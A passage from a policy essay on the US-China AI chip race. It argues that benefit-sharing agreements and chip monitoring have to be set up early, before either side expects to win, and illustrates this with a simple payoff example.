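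The more serious objection is that economic pressure can convince a rival that it is losing and has little time left, as the oil embargo did in Japan in 1941. The comparison is imperfect because Japan was using up oil it could not replace, whereas the chips China already owns keep working and it can make less advanced ones itself. China's response has also been restrained so far. It has threatened retaliation, but Xi gave Trump an unusually warm welcome in Shenzhen. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero interprets the welcome as an attempt to stop a spiral of controls. If she is right, China still expects bargaining to help.

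Pressure would be more dangerous if China believed the race was nearly over. The United States could reduce that danger by clearly offering to relax its controls if China accepted monitoring, and warning that it would tighten them after a proven breach. China would then have something to lose by cheating. But China would have to trust the offer, and it has reason to doubt it because Iran lost sanctions relief in 2018 while complying with its nuclear agreement. China's control of critical minerals lets it retaliate in kind, which might discourage the United States from breaking the deal.

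### What has to come first

The two sides have to agree to share benefits before either is confident of winning. Suppose first place is worth 100 and second place nothing, and an agreement would give the winner 60 and the loser 40. At even odds, each side expects 50 with or without the agreement, but the agreement removes the risk of ending up with nothing. A side that becomes 90 per cent sure of victory expects 90 without the agreement and 58 with it, so it will no longer sign. Limits on what the winner may do become harder to negotiate for the same reason.

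Monitoring also needs to start early. Inspectors have to count chips before owners scatter or hide them, and they need records of ordinary training runs to recognise an unusual one. The parties should define breaches and penalties before either knows who will be accused. If checks begin only near the end of the race, the first thing the party behind learns from them may be that it has lost. This is a reason to have the sharing agreement in place before monitoring reveals a large gap.

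Either side can improve its own security and resilience without the other's consent, but this also takes years. Starting early and improving defences gradually is less likely to alarm a rival than rushing to do so during a crisis. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, similarly argue that the United States and China need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency. A hotline is one of the few measures that governments could still set up late in a race, because it doesn't require either side to give up an advantage.

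The conditions for an early agreement may still exist. McGuire believes the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to think it can catch up, so neither has to negotiate expecting certain defeat. That could change quickly if AI research continues to accelerate. Pacing would give governments more time to negotiate, but the extra time would help only if they used it to agree on how the loser will be treated before they know who will lose.
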